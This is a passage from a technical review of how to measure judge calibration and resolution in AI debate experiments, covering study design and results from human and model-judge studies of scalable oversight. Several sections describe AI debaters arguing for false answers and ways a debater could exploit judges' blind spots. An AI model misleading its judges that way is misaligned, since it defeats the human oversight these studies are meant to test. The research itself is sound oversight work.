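The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. If several claims come from one debate, the analyst should draw whole debates in step 2.

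No bootstrap is exact for this kind of data, but Owen shows that this one tends to overstate uncertainty. In the example, it would put the design effect at about 11.65 and make the intervals about 10% too wide. But Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. A team with 60 claims should therefore simulate studies in which it knows the true value and check how often the intervals contain it.

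### Judges whose errors cancel

Pooling judges can make a badly calibrated group look perfectly calibrated. Suppose that when half the judges say 80%, the claims are true 65% of the time, and when the other half say 80%, the claims are true 95% of the time. Across all the judges, the claims are true 80% of the time, so the pooled calibration error is zero, even though each judge has a squared calibration error of 0.15² = 0.0225 at that answer.

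The problem is visible in the spread between judges. With 12 different claims each at that answer, the judges' observed frequencies would have a standard deviation of about 12 points if all were calibrated and about 18 in the mixed group. Twenty judges are enough to detect this difference, even though none has enough claims for a useful test alone.

A hierarchical model estimates each judge separately but assumes that the judges come from a common population. *LearnLM* (2024), an evaluation of AI tutors, used such models because each expert rated each system several times. In the simplest version, the estimate for one judge is a weighted average of that judge's result and the group's, where

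weight on the judge's own result = variance between judges / (variance between judges + sampling variance).

Suppose the true frequencies at "80%" have a standard deviation of 8 points between judges, and the group's average is 78%. One judge gave 80% to 12 claims, and seven of them (58%) were true. The weight on this judge's own frequency is 0.0064 / (0.0064 + 0.0133) = 0.32, so the model's estimate is 78 − 0.32 × 20, or about 72%. This is usually closer to the truth than 58%, but it makes an unusual judge look more ordinary.

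Errors can also cancel within one judge, as with the earlier judge who gave 80% to both arithmetical and historical claims. Dey and colleagues simulated a case in which the errors of two subgroups cancelled at each stated confidence. A test that used only the confidence could not detect the errors, but a test that also used the subgroups did. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves a related result about building predictors. When the number of groups grows as the permitted error shrinks, halving the error within every group takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for overall calibration. A debater who recognises such groups can exploit errors that a small study would miss.

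### A plan for 20 judges and 60 claims

In this plan, every judge assesses all 60 claims, each from a different debate. If each judgment takes 15 minutes, each judge needs 15 hours. The experimenter randomly draws 15 true and 15 false claims from a pool of claims whose truth is settled. Debaters then choose another 15 true claims that they expect judges to reject and 15 false claims that they expect judges to accept. Judges choose their probability estimates from 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%.

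The next table shows the expected precision for calibrated judges who use the five answers equally often. Their verdicts are right 80% of the time, if an answer of 50% counts as a coin toss. The margins are approximate 95% ranges, calculated by treating the 60 claims as one set and using the variance shares from the earlier example.

| Measure | One judge | Average of 20 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% ± 10 points | 80% ± 7 points |
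| Brier score | 0.133 ± 0.053 | 0.133 ± 0.037 |
| Frequency of true claims rated 80% | 80% ± 23 points | 80% ± 10 points |
| Resolution | 0.117 ± 0.050 | 0.117 ± 0.035 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 by design | 0.25 by design |

The study could show that a judge like this has skill. The Brier score would be clearly below 0.25, and the 15 true and 15 false claims in the random half alone would usually be enough to show discrimination. However, about one in twenty judges with no skill would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. The study could also show that resolution is well above zero, but it could reliably rank two judges only if their accuracies differed by about 17 points.

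A study with only 12 claims at "80%" per judge could not establish that any one judge is calibrated. An exact test would have only a 12% chance of detecting that the true frequency is 70%. It could never detect underconfidence, because all 12 claims would come true for a calibrated judge about 7% of the time, which is too often for the test to reject calibration. Arawjo's software reports no statistics on fewer than 15 items. A perfectly calibrated judge would also show an average calibration error of 0.011 before any bias correction, about the same as the overconfident judge in the earlier comparison, who said 90% and 10%.

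Pooling the judges' answers helps only a little, because the judges would give "80%" about 240 times but there are only 60 outcomes. If the claims were a random sample, the study would have at best a 50% chance of detecting a ten-point error at that answer and about an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point error. Fixing the base rate narrows the margin of error somewhat, depending on how much the claims differ in difficulty.

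Comparing the two halves would show whether debaters can find claims that the judges tend to get wrong, but only if the effect is large. The same people judge both halves, so differences between judges largely cancel, and the study has 80% power to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to about 63%. Each judge has only about six claims per answer in each half, which is too few to compare calibration. Because the experimenter told the debaters how many true and false claims to choose, the selected half also cannot show how often a claim rated 80% would be true if debaters chose freely.

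The plan has no comparison group. Nobody can judge a claim afresh after seeing it argued, so to test whether debate helps, ten judges could read debates while the other ten hear a single adviser on the same claims. If the claims were equally difficult in both conditions, this design would detect an accuracy difference of about 12 points when accuracy is near 80%, and about 15 points when it is near 65%. Rahman and colleagues found a 10-point difference between debate and a single adviser, which a study of this size would probably miss.

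## Experiments with human judges in debates

In four experiments, people judged debates and stated how sure they were. None reports calibration error and resolution separately, but the published accuracies, scores and confidence ratings allow rough estimates of both.

Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers and could show the judge short verified quotations. The judge had not read it, gave a probability for each answer in every round, and chose when to stop. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. People argued in 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and GPT-4 argued in another 87 debates and 76 consultancies.

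*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* kept this kind of question but used AI models as debaters and advisers throughout. The study trained 30 judges and kept 21, chosen for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. These judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions, on a scale from 5% to 95%.

Rahman and colleagues wanted judges who already had opinions, so they recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser. The study has 448 sessions of each kind, covering 121 claims.

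Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules. Participants chose between two statements and rated their confidence before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each person judged only once. In the main comparison, 92 people read a debate and 80 questioned an adviser instead.

### How well the verdicts separated true from false

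When half the claims are true and judges are equally accurate on true and false ones, the earlier formula for the resolution of verdicts reduces to

(accuracy − 0.5)².

If they are more accurate on one kind than the other, the resolution is somewhat higher. The table applies this formula to the published accuracies, so the last two columns are approximate.

| Experiment | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, consultancy | Resolution, debate | Resolution, consultancy |
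|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human debaters | 84% | 74% | 0.116 | 0.058 |
| Stories, AI debaters | 88% | 78% | 0.144 | 0.078 |
| COVID-19 claims | 70.1% | 60.0% | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Scientific discoveries | 57.6% | 48.8% | 0.006 | 0.000 |

Accuracy was about ten points higher with debate in every experiment, but the gain in resolution ranged from 0.006 to 0.066. A ten-point gain in accuracy raises resolution more when the judge is already well above 50%. The judges of stories probably did best because they could rely on verified quotations. In the experiment with AI debaters, people without any transcript got 60% of the story questions right.

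In two of these comparisons, the debate and consultancy sessions differed in more than format. Michael and colleagues added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed in between. Rahman and colleagues ran consultancy first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully. Initial accuracy was similar in the two sets of sessions, at 63.2% for debate and 61.4% for consultancy, so the chosen judges did not know much more about COVID-19 than the full group. However, they may have read more carefully, and they had practice from the consultancy sessions.

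Carro and colleagues found that judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = .028, adjusted for multiple tests). Nineteen judges switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. This is good evidence that the debates changed minds in the right direction, but weaker evidence that the judges ended up better than chance, since the margin of error on 57.6% is about ten points either way. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve.

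Because resolution ignores direction, it was slightly higher before the debate (about 0.008), when the judges were mostly wrong, than afterwards (about 0.006).

### The Brier score as a name for calibration

Greater accuracy can also lower a Brier score, but both *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* and Rahman and colleagues treat a lower score as better calibration. Suppose the judges in the experiment with AI debaters had always stated their accuracy under each method as their confidence. They would have been perfectly calibrated under both methods, yet they would have scored 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.106 with debate and 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.172 with consultancy. We would therefore expect a lower score for debate even if calibration did not differ.

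The paper's calibration plots are better evidence, and they show that the judges of debates were underconfident. The scale contributed slightly to this, because even a judge who was certain could report at most 95%. The paper plots its Brier scores without printing the values, so readers cannot compare the actual judges with a constant judge.

Rahman and colleagues do print theirs. Since they scored confidence in the verdict, the best constant judge again states the judges' own accuracy.

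| | Accuracy | Brier score | Best constant judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.039 |
| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0.021 |
| Before consultancy | 61.4% | 0.266 | 0.237 | 0.029 |
| After consultancy | 60.0% | 0.335 | 0.240 | 0.095 |

The last column equals calibration error minus resolution. It is positive in every row, so the judges would have scored better by giving the same rating every time, even without knowing their exact accuracy. Any fixed rating from 56% to 84% would have beaten their score of 0.231 after a debate, and any fixed rating from 30% to 90% would have beaten their score of 0.335 after consultancy.

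With 448 judgments, a difference of 0.02 could be chance, so the ratings after a debate may have been about as good as a constant estimate. The difference of 0.095 after consultancy is too large to be chance. Since resolution cannot be negative, the calibration error after consultancy was at least 0.095, nearly ten times that of the earlier example judge who said 90% and 10%.

Debate lowered the Brier score by 0.041. Higher accuracy accounts for 0.023 of this, and the other 0.018 is some mixture of better calibration and better resolution. Consultancy raised the score by 0.069, nearly all of it because judges' confidence ratings got worse. Most of debate's final advantage over consultancy in Brier score therefore comes from the harm that a single adviser did to those ratings.

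### Estimating the components before the arguments

For judges at three levels of initial confidence, Rahman and colleagues published final accuracy and how often judges changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Only certain whole numbers of judges fit all these percentages, so the accuracy of the judges' first answers can be worked out. The next table combines the debate and consultancy sessions.

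| Initial confidence | Judgments | Right before any argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | 115 | 53% |
| 40 to 70 | 317 | 56% |
| 70 to 100 | 464 | 69% |

These groups give a resolution of about 0.005. The combined Brier score was 0.269 and the uncertainty was 0.235, so the calibration error was about 0.039. Finer groups would raise the estimates of calibration error and resolution by equal amounts. Either way, miscalibration raised these judges' Brier score by much more than their sense of which answers they knew lowered it.

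Part of that calibration error may come from people who used low numbers to mean they were guessing, since those who gave ratings below 40 were right about half the time. If their ratings averaged 25, this group would contribute 0.010, a quarter of the total.

Initial confidence did not predict who would be right after a debate. Final accuracy was 77% in the least confident group, 67% in the middle group and 71% in the most confident group. Carro and colleagues also found that people who began less confident gained about four points more from debate, though the difference could be due to chance.

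### What confidence adds to a verdict

If judges are equally accurate on both answers at each level of confidence, the resolution of their probabilities equals the resolution of their verdicts plus that of their confidence ratings. Three of the studies give enough detail to estimate both parts by splitting the judgments into a more confident group and the rest.

| Judgments | More confident group | Right in that group | Right in the rest | Resolution from verdicts | Added by confidence |
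|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, AI debaters, after debate | 75% or more (65% of judgments) | 94% | 77% | 0.144 | 0.007 |
| COVID-19, before any argument | about 70 or more (52%) | 69% | 55% | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Discoveries, after debate | 85 or more (28%) | 75% | 56% | 0.013 | 0.007 |

The last row combines people who only read a debate and people who also discussed it later. The resolution figures are all approximate, and a finer split would probably raise them slightly.

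Confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones in all three groups. It raised total resolution by only about 5% for the accurate judges of stories. The other two groups' verdicts were not much better than guesses, and confidence raised resolution by about a third for one group and about half for the other. An evaluator who keeps only the verdicts therefore loses a larger share of the information from weak judges than from strong ones.

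The ratings still need correcting before they can be read as probabilities. In the study of discoveries, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more were right 75% of the time. Michael and colleagues found that judges who were at least 95% sure after debates between people were right 88% of the time, barely above the judges' 84% accuracy across all such debates.

### When overconfidence cancels accuracy

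Michael and colleagues measured calibration directly by sorting judges' final answers into confidence bins ten percentage points wide and averaging the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy. With human debaters, the gap was 0.11 for debate and 0.17 for consultancy. These gaps imply calibration errors of at least 0.012 and 0.029 on the Brier scale, though chance inflates both figures somewhat. Even perfectly calibrated judges who used all the bins equally would have an expected gap of about 0.06 over 154 debates.

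Their judges also competed on a logarithmic score, with a small deduction for each extra round. Adding the deductions back gives the approximate average penalty for the stated probabilities alone. Lower penalties are better, and a judge who always says 50% gets a penalty of 1.

| Who argued | Accuracy | Judges' penalty | Best constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 84% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
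| People, consultancy | 74% | about 1.0 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4, debate | 78% | about 1.0 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 80% | about 1.0 | 0.72 |

In three of the four conditions, judges chose the right answer at least 74% of the time but scored about as badly as someone who always said 50%, because their calibration error was about as large as their resolution. This can easily happen with the logarithmic score, because the penalty for a wrong answer rises from 2.3 at 80% confidence to 6.6 at 99%. A judge who is right 88% of the time would average a penalty of 0.58 by always giving 95% confidence, but 0.81 by always giving 99%.

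When Michael and colleagues included the answers from every round, debates with GPT-4 had the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy of the four conditions. They attribute this to the many answers between 50% and 60%, a range in which the judges were better calibrated. They also estimate that these debates gave the judge almost no information per round. Ranking the conditions by calibration alone would therefore put one of the least informative first.

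Carro and colleagues published average confidence but no Brier score. In the debate group, confidence rose from 58 to 68 and accuracy from 41% to 58%, so the gap between them narrowed from 17 points to 10. In the consultancy group, confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell from 51% to 49%, so the gap widened from 6 points to 25.

These figures treat the ratings as probabilities. If a rating of 0 instead meant a coin toss and 100 meant certainty, overconfidence fell from 38 points to 26 with debate and rose from 27 to 38 with consultancy. On either reading, debate reduced overconfidence and consultancy increased it, which agrees with the COVID-19 study.

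Discussion among the judges had an effect more like that of consultancy. After reading a debate, 127 judges discussed it in small groups. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71, while their accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63%.

### Whole questions, few answers and untrained debaters

In all four experiments, judges ruled on the whole question. None of the experiments had debaters break a claim down and send a single leaf claim to the judge, as the protocols in the proofs require. A leaf claim may be easier to judge because it is narrower, or harder because a debater has chosen it, so the accuracies above do not reliably predict how accurately people would judge in those protocols.

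Each judge also gave too few answers to show whether that judge was calibrated. In the experiment with AI debaters, each judge gave about 11 answers under each of four methods. In the COVID-19 study, each gave about nine answers after debates, and in the study of discoveries, each gave one. Even the pooled results are imprecise. If 154 final answers are spread evenly over five bins, each bin has about 31, and the margin of error is roughly 14 percentage points when 80% of the answers in a bin are right.

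The debaters had little chance to learn what fools a human judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* generated 16 versions of each argument and used the one that GPT-4-Turbo rated most persuasive. This selects somewhat for persuasiveness, but according to a model's preferences rather than a person's. In 67% of the debates that judges in that study got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, so the judges might have scored better with stronger debaters.

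Rahman and colleagues told their debaters that winning mattered more than honesty, but did not train them to win. Michael and colleagues note that their dishonest debaters may have given up too easily or missed strategies that would have worked. Carro and colleagues assigned fixed statements and did not tell the debaters what the judge believed. They say their results concern average performance, not the claims on which an adversary could do the most damage.

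*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which people with no programming experience judged arguments about the output of computer code. The researchers dropped the project mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus could not argue well enough for wrong answers to easy questions.

The consultancy results show how much a judge's apparent calibration can depend on how often the adviser is wrong. In the COVID-19 study, judges were right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued against it. Overall accuracy was 60% because the experimenters made the adviser wrong about half the time. If the adviser had been right nine times in ten and judges had responded in the same way, their accuracy would have been about 79%, and the same confidence ratings would have looked much less excessive.

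## Experiments with model judges and trained estimators

A model judge can assess thousands of claims cheaply, so experiments with models can measure calibration error and resolution much more precisely than the studies of people could. These experiments are also directly relevant to prover-estimator debate, where an AI system states nearly all the probabilities.

### A first attempt to train an estimator

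In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained both sides of a prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Each debate started with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover broke this claim into subclaims, and the estimator rated them. At the end of each short debate, larger models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) served as the oracle, deciding by majority vote over several checks.

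Both sides began as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. After each batch of debates, Guan and Hou updated the estimator to lower its Brier score against the oracle's labels. After every fifth batch, they updated the prover with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding subclaims the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its Brier score fluctuated without steady improvement. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. In the runs with 3- and 8-billion-parameter models, the reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion version, the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage.

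Guan and Hou describe the estimator's training as optimising calibration, but the Brier score also rewards resolution. If about half the subclaims were true, training should have pushed an estimator that could not tell true subclaims from false ones towards answers near 50%. Verdicts that are right 60% of the time on such a set have a resolution of only (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01. Even after perfect recalibration, they would score 0.24, against 0.25 for a constant 50%. The estimator could therefore have gained almost nothing over a constant 50% by adjusting its probabilities, unless it also learned to tell true subclaims from false ones.

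The total Brier score can also mislead when the estimator fails to give a valid probability. In a baseline without training, a few debates received a perfect score of 0 for this reason.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn, not merely to scale. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The models were small, and the largest run took four days for 120 rounds of training. The debates were too shallow for the obfuscated arguments the protocol is meant to handle. The oracle's mistakes made the rewards noisy, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Because the prover barely changed, the experiment also does not show how an estimator would fare against an opponent that had learned to exploit it. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator alone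 on clean subclaims until its Brier score improves, then giving it an opponent.

A good estimator would also need consistent probabilities. Matta and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on two-step questions. Answering such a question correctly requires getting the second step right, so confidence in the whole should never exceed confidence in the second step once the first answer is given. They measured confidence by agreement among 16 sampled answers and found that confidence in the whole was higher on 31% of questions. An estimator with this fault would lose to the prover on the protocol's consistency check. Calibration error cannot reveal the fault because it compares probabilities only with outcomes, not with each other.

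### Low calibration error with little resolution

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, had Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, answer 10,705 questions. About 98% came from SQuAD, a test in which the answer appears in a given passage. The model was right 81% of the time. Alves and Vermeersch then compared ways of estimating the probability that each answer was right, including these four:

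- The same model judged the answer in a separate call.
- The model stated a score along with its answer.
- A formula averaged the probabilities the model had assigned to the words of its answer.
- A small classifier, trained on graded answers, predicted correctness from the model's internal activations.

The table gives 95% intervals in brackets. The last column shows the share of answers a user could accept without review while keeping 95% of the accepted answers correct.

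| Source of the probability | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score | After recalibration | Accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 0.064 (0.061–0.068) | 0.07 (0.06–0.07) | 0.16 | 0.09 | 62.1% |
| Word probabilities | 0.051 (0.048–0.054) | 0.029 (0.026–0.032) | 0.13 | 0.10 | 15.4% |
| Model as judge | 0.029 (0.026–0.032) | 0.018 (0.016–0.021) | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.5% |
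| Score stated with the answer | 0.012 (0.011–0.014) | 0.006 (0.005–0.007) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0% |

Ranking these methods by calibration error exactly reverses their ranking by resolution. The two methods that prompt the model for a number had low calibration error because their answers clustered near the base rate. Across all questions, the model gave only 13 different probabilities as a judge and 8 when scoring itself.

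The trained classifier did no better than a constant prediction of 81% on the raw Brier score, because its calibration error cancelled out its resolution. Alves and Vermeersch recalibrated it using ten-fold cross-validation, which reduced its calibration error to 0.0001. Recalibration barely helped the confidence score stated with the answer, which had little resolution.

The correction depends on the new questions resembling the old ones. On six other sets of questions, the model was right only 65% of the time. The classifier still ranked answers fairly well, with an average ROC area of 0.82, down from 0.88. But 88% of the answers it rated above 50% were right, down from 95%. These results come from one small model, and a larger judge might do better.

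*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three confidence signals in five Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on factual questions and mathematics problems. Over all the test questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.036 for stated confidence (95% interval 0.024 to 0.061), 0.037 for a classifier reading internal activations (0.031 to 0.058), and 0.043 for agreement among ten sampled answers (0.035 to 0.061). Chance could easily explain these differences, and each signal covered a different set of questions.

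On the 842 questions that had all three signals, resolution was 0.064 for agreement among samples, 0.052 for the classifier and 0.032 for stated confidence. Agreement was less well calibrated than stated confidence, with an average gap of 0.070 against 0.037, but it still had the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Sampling ten answers to measure agreement takes about ten times as much computation. Ghosh and colleagues give no intervals for the resolution figures.

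Their results also show how much a stated probability can depend on the form of the question. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five verbal labels, or decided whether to answer under a rule that scored a right answer +1, a wrong answer −2 and a pass 0. Under that rule, answering gives a higher expected score than passing if the probability of being right is above two thirds. But the models passed 27% of the time when they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. The rank correlations between the three forms ranged from −0.07 to 0.25.

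Stated confidence is not always well calibrated. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), reasoning models stated probabilities with high calibration error and low resolution, while classifiers using the models' internal activations had almost no calibration error and higher resolution. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) had four models judge entries in a coding contest, and their average gaps ranged from 0.063 to 0.304. The judge with the best discrimination, a DeepSeek model, noticeably lowered its score for 27 of 180 edits that did not change what the code did, a sensitivity that a debater could exploit.

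Larger models have shown only modest skill when forecasting without looking anything up. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) used 3,000 questions from a prediction market. On the roughly 1,500 that resolved after the end of June 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always forecasting the base rate. Their resolution therefore exceeded their calibration error by only 0.024 to 0.033. Opus 4.6 scored slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1.

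### Training a judge to give graded rewards

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes an early training experiment that required a judge whose probabilities could serve as rewards. The researchers found that GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident when asked for a probability and sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants defended the right answer only half the time. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on human judgments of 851 debates and 760 consultancies, and used the probability it assigned to each debater's name as its confidence. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated on held-out transcripts, but about 10% of the human verdicts in its training data may have been wrong.

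To train a debater, Arnesen and colleagues sampled two speeches for the same side and compared the judge's confidence in that side after each. The debater learned to prefer one speech over the other with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−7 × difference in confidence)).

If the judge's confidence is 0.8 after one speech and 0.7 after the other, the target is 0.67. A judge that is ten points too high both times, at 0.9 and 0.8, produces the same target, so this miscalibration does no harm. A judge that exaggerates the difference, giving 0.95 and 0.80, raises the target to 0.74. If the judge gives 0.5 both times, the target is 0.5 and the debater learns nothing about which speech is better.

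A judge with high resolution across questions may not distinguish usefully between speeches. A judge who knew every answer and ignored the arguments would have perfect resolution but would reward all speeches for the same side equally. Still, in practice, debaters trained on graded confidence clearly beat one trained only on which speech had scored higher.

On 433 reading questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with the initial ones. Training consultants produced no such gain. Averaged over all stages of training, accuracy was 77% with debate and 68% with a single consultant. It was 75% when the judge read side-by-side arguments from two consultants who never saw each other's arguments, so most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from the judge reading both sides.

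### Scoring the protocol

A useless protocol can still have high judge accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge who believes whatever an AI system chooses to argue. One Claude model they tested argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be very accurate, even though the system would be rewarded just as much for lying.

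They propose the agent score difference, which compares what an AI system earns by arguing for the truth with what it earns by arguing for a falsehood:

ln(judge's probability for the true answer, when the AI defends it) − ln(judge's probability for the false answer, when the AI defends that instead).

In one example, the judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. The score is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 = 0.29, which is positive, so the system does better by telling the truth. The credulous judge believes both with probability 1, so the score is zero.

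The example is easier to compare with Murphy's terms if each claim is "the answer this AI defends is correct" and half of the claims are true. The judge assigns 0.8 to every true claim and 0.6 to every false one. At a 50% cutoff it accepts every claim and is right half the time. Its calibration error is (0.04 + 0.36)/2 = 0.20, but its resolution is 0.25, the maximum. If it assigned 0.6 to the true claims and 0.8 to the false ones, the resolution would still be 0.25, but the agent score difference would become −0.29. The agent score difference therefore depends on whether true claims get the higher probability, as discrimination does. It also depends on the size of the gap. A judge that assigned 0.51 to true claims and 0.49 to false ones would score only 0.04, although its ROC area would still be 1.

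Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also define a version based on the Brier score. Their formula simplifies to twice the difference between the two probabilities, which is twice Yates's slope for these claims. They applied it to 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, consultancy 0.28 to 0.37, and the judge without any help 1.24. Halving these scores gives the average probability advantage of truthful answers, which was about 0.7 with debate, 0.62 with no help and 0.14 to 0.18 with consultancy. The small sample gives only weak support for debate's lead over the unaided judge, but consultancy made the judge much worse. These are averages, and the researchers note that a protocol's worst cases may matter more for safety.

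### Debate as a way to label answers

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a weak judge label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong. In debate, a proposer answered a programming or logic problem, and a critic assessed the answer and was free to agree or disagree. In consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The main measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers. The table shows the gain from debate over consultancy in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

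| Debater and judge | Problems | Gain in macro-F1 | Gain in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 976 programming | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 14.3 (10.8 to 17.5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 120 logic | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 14.0 (6.3 to 22.1) |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 119 logic | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 13.1 (4.8 to 21.2) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 975 programming | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 1.1 (−1.1 to 3.1) |
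| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 988 programming | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | −0.7 (interval includes 0) |

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report the balanced accuracy figures in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, where a commenter had objected that macro-F1 favours judges who say "right" and "wrong" about equally often. Random verdicts with the same shares of "right" and "wrong" as the larger Qwen judge's would have had a macro-F1 of 0.498 with debate and 0.487 with consultancy, so this bias explains only about one point of the gain.

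Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge labels correctly. The change in β − α is twice the change in balanced accuracy, where β is the rate at which the judge rejects false claims and α is the rate at which it rejects true ones. For the larger Qwen pair, β − α rose by about 0.29 and overall accuracy rose by 7.6 points. Since about 74% of the proposer's answers were right, these figures imply that the share of wrong answers the judge caught rose by about 28 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected did not rise.

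Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked less after hearing a critic. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of consultancy verdicts and 31% of debate verdicts. Rebuttals made no measurable difference.

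The gain also depended on how well the judge could do alone. A simpler prompt improved the larger Qwen pair's consultancy results and halved debate's advantage to 7.3 points. Replacing the judge with a model as large as the debaters cut the advantage to 3.3 points. On mathematics problems, the gpt-oss judge had a macro-F1 of 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the proposed answer. On these problems, debate only avoided the harm done by one-sided advocacy.

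Much of the judges' improvement depended on the critic being right. The larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The critics had no incentive to mislead, so these results do not show how the judges would cope with a critic trained to win. The judges also gave verdicts without probabilities, so their calibration was not measured.

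### From model judges to human ones

The confidence studies show that a model can have low calibration error and still be nearly useless for sorting claims. This finding applies directly to estimators, because an estimator is a language model. The studies cannot establish whether a person judging a leaf claim would have the same fault.

In the most direct comparison, Carro and colleagues ran more than 40 experiments with weaker models as judges, using the same ten discoveries they had used with people. People corrected their judgments after reading debates, but the weaker models did not. A developer who tested only those models would have underestimated how much debate could help human judges.

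Training a model on human judgments narrows the difference only for debates like those in its training data. Arnesen and colleagues trained a judge on consultancies by people and GPT-4 Turbo. When the consultant was a newly fine-tuned Llama model, the judge sided with it only 36% of the time, although the consultant argued for the right answer in half the cases. Arnesen and colleagues could not tell whether the Llama model argued less well or was unfamiliar to the judge.

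A panel of different models might not reveal such errors either. In the prediction-market study, the correlation between two models' squared errors on the same question averaged 0.62 for events after June 2025. Models that agree may therefore share a mistake, and checking whether people also make it requires having them judge the same claims.
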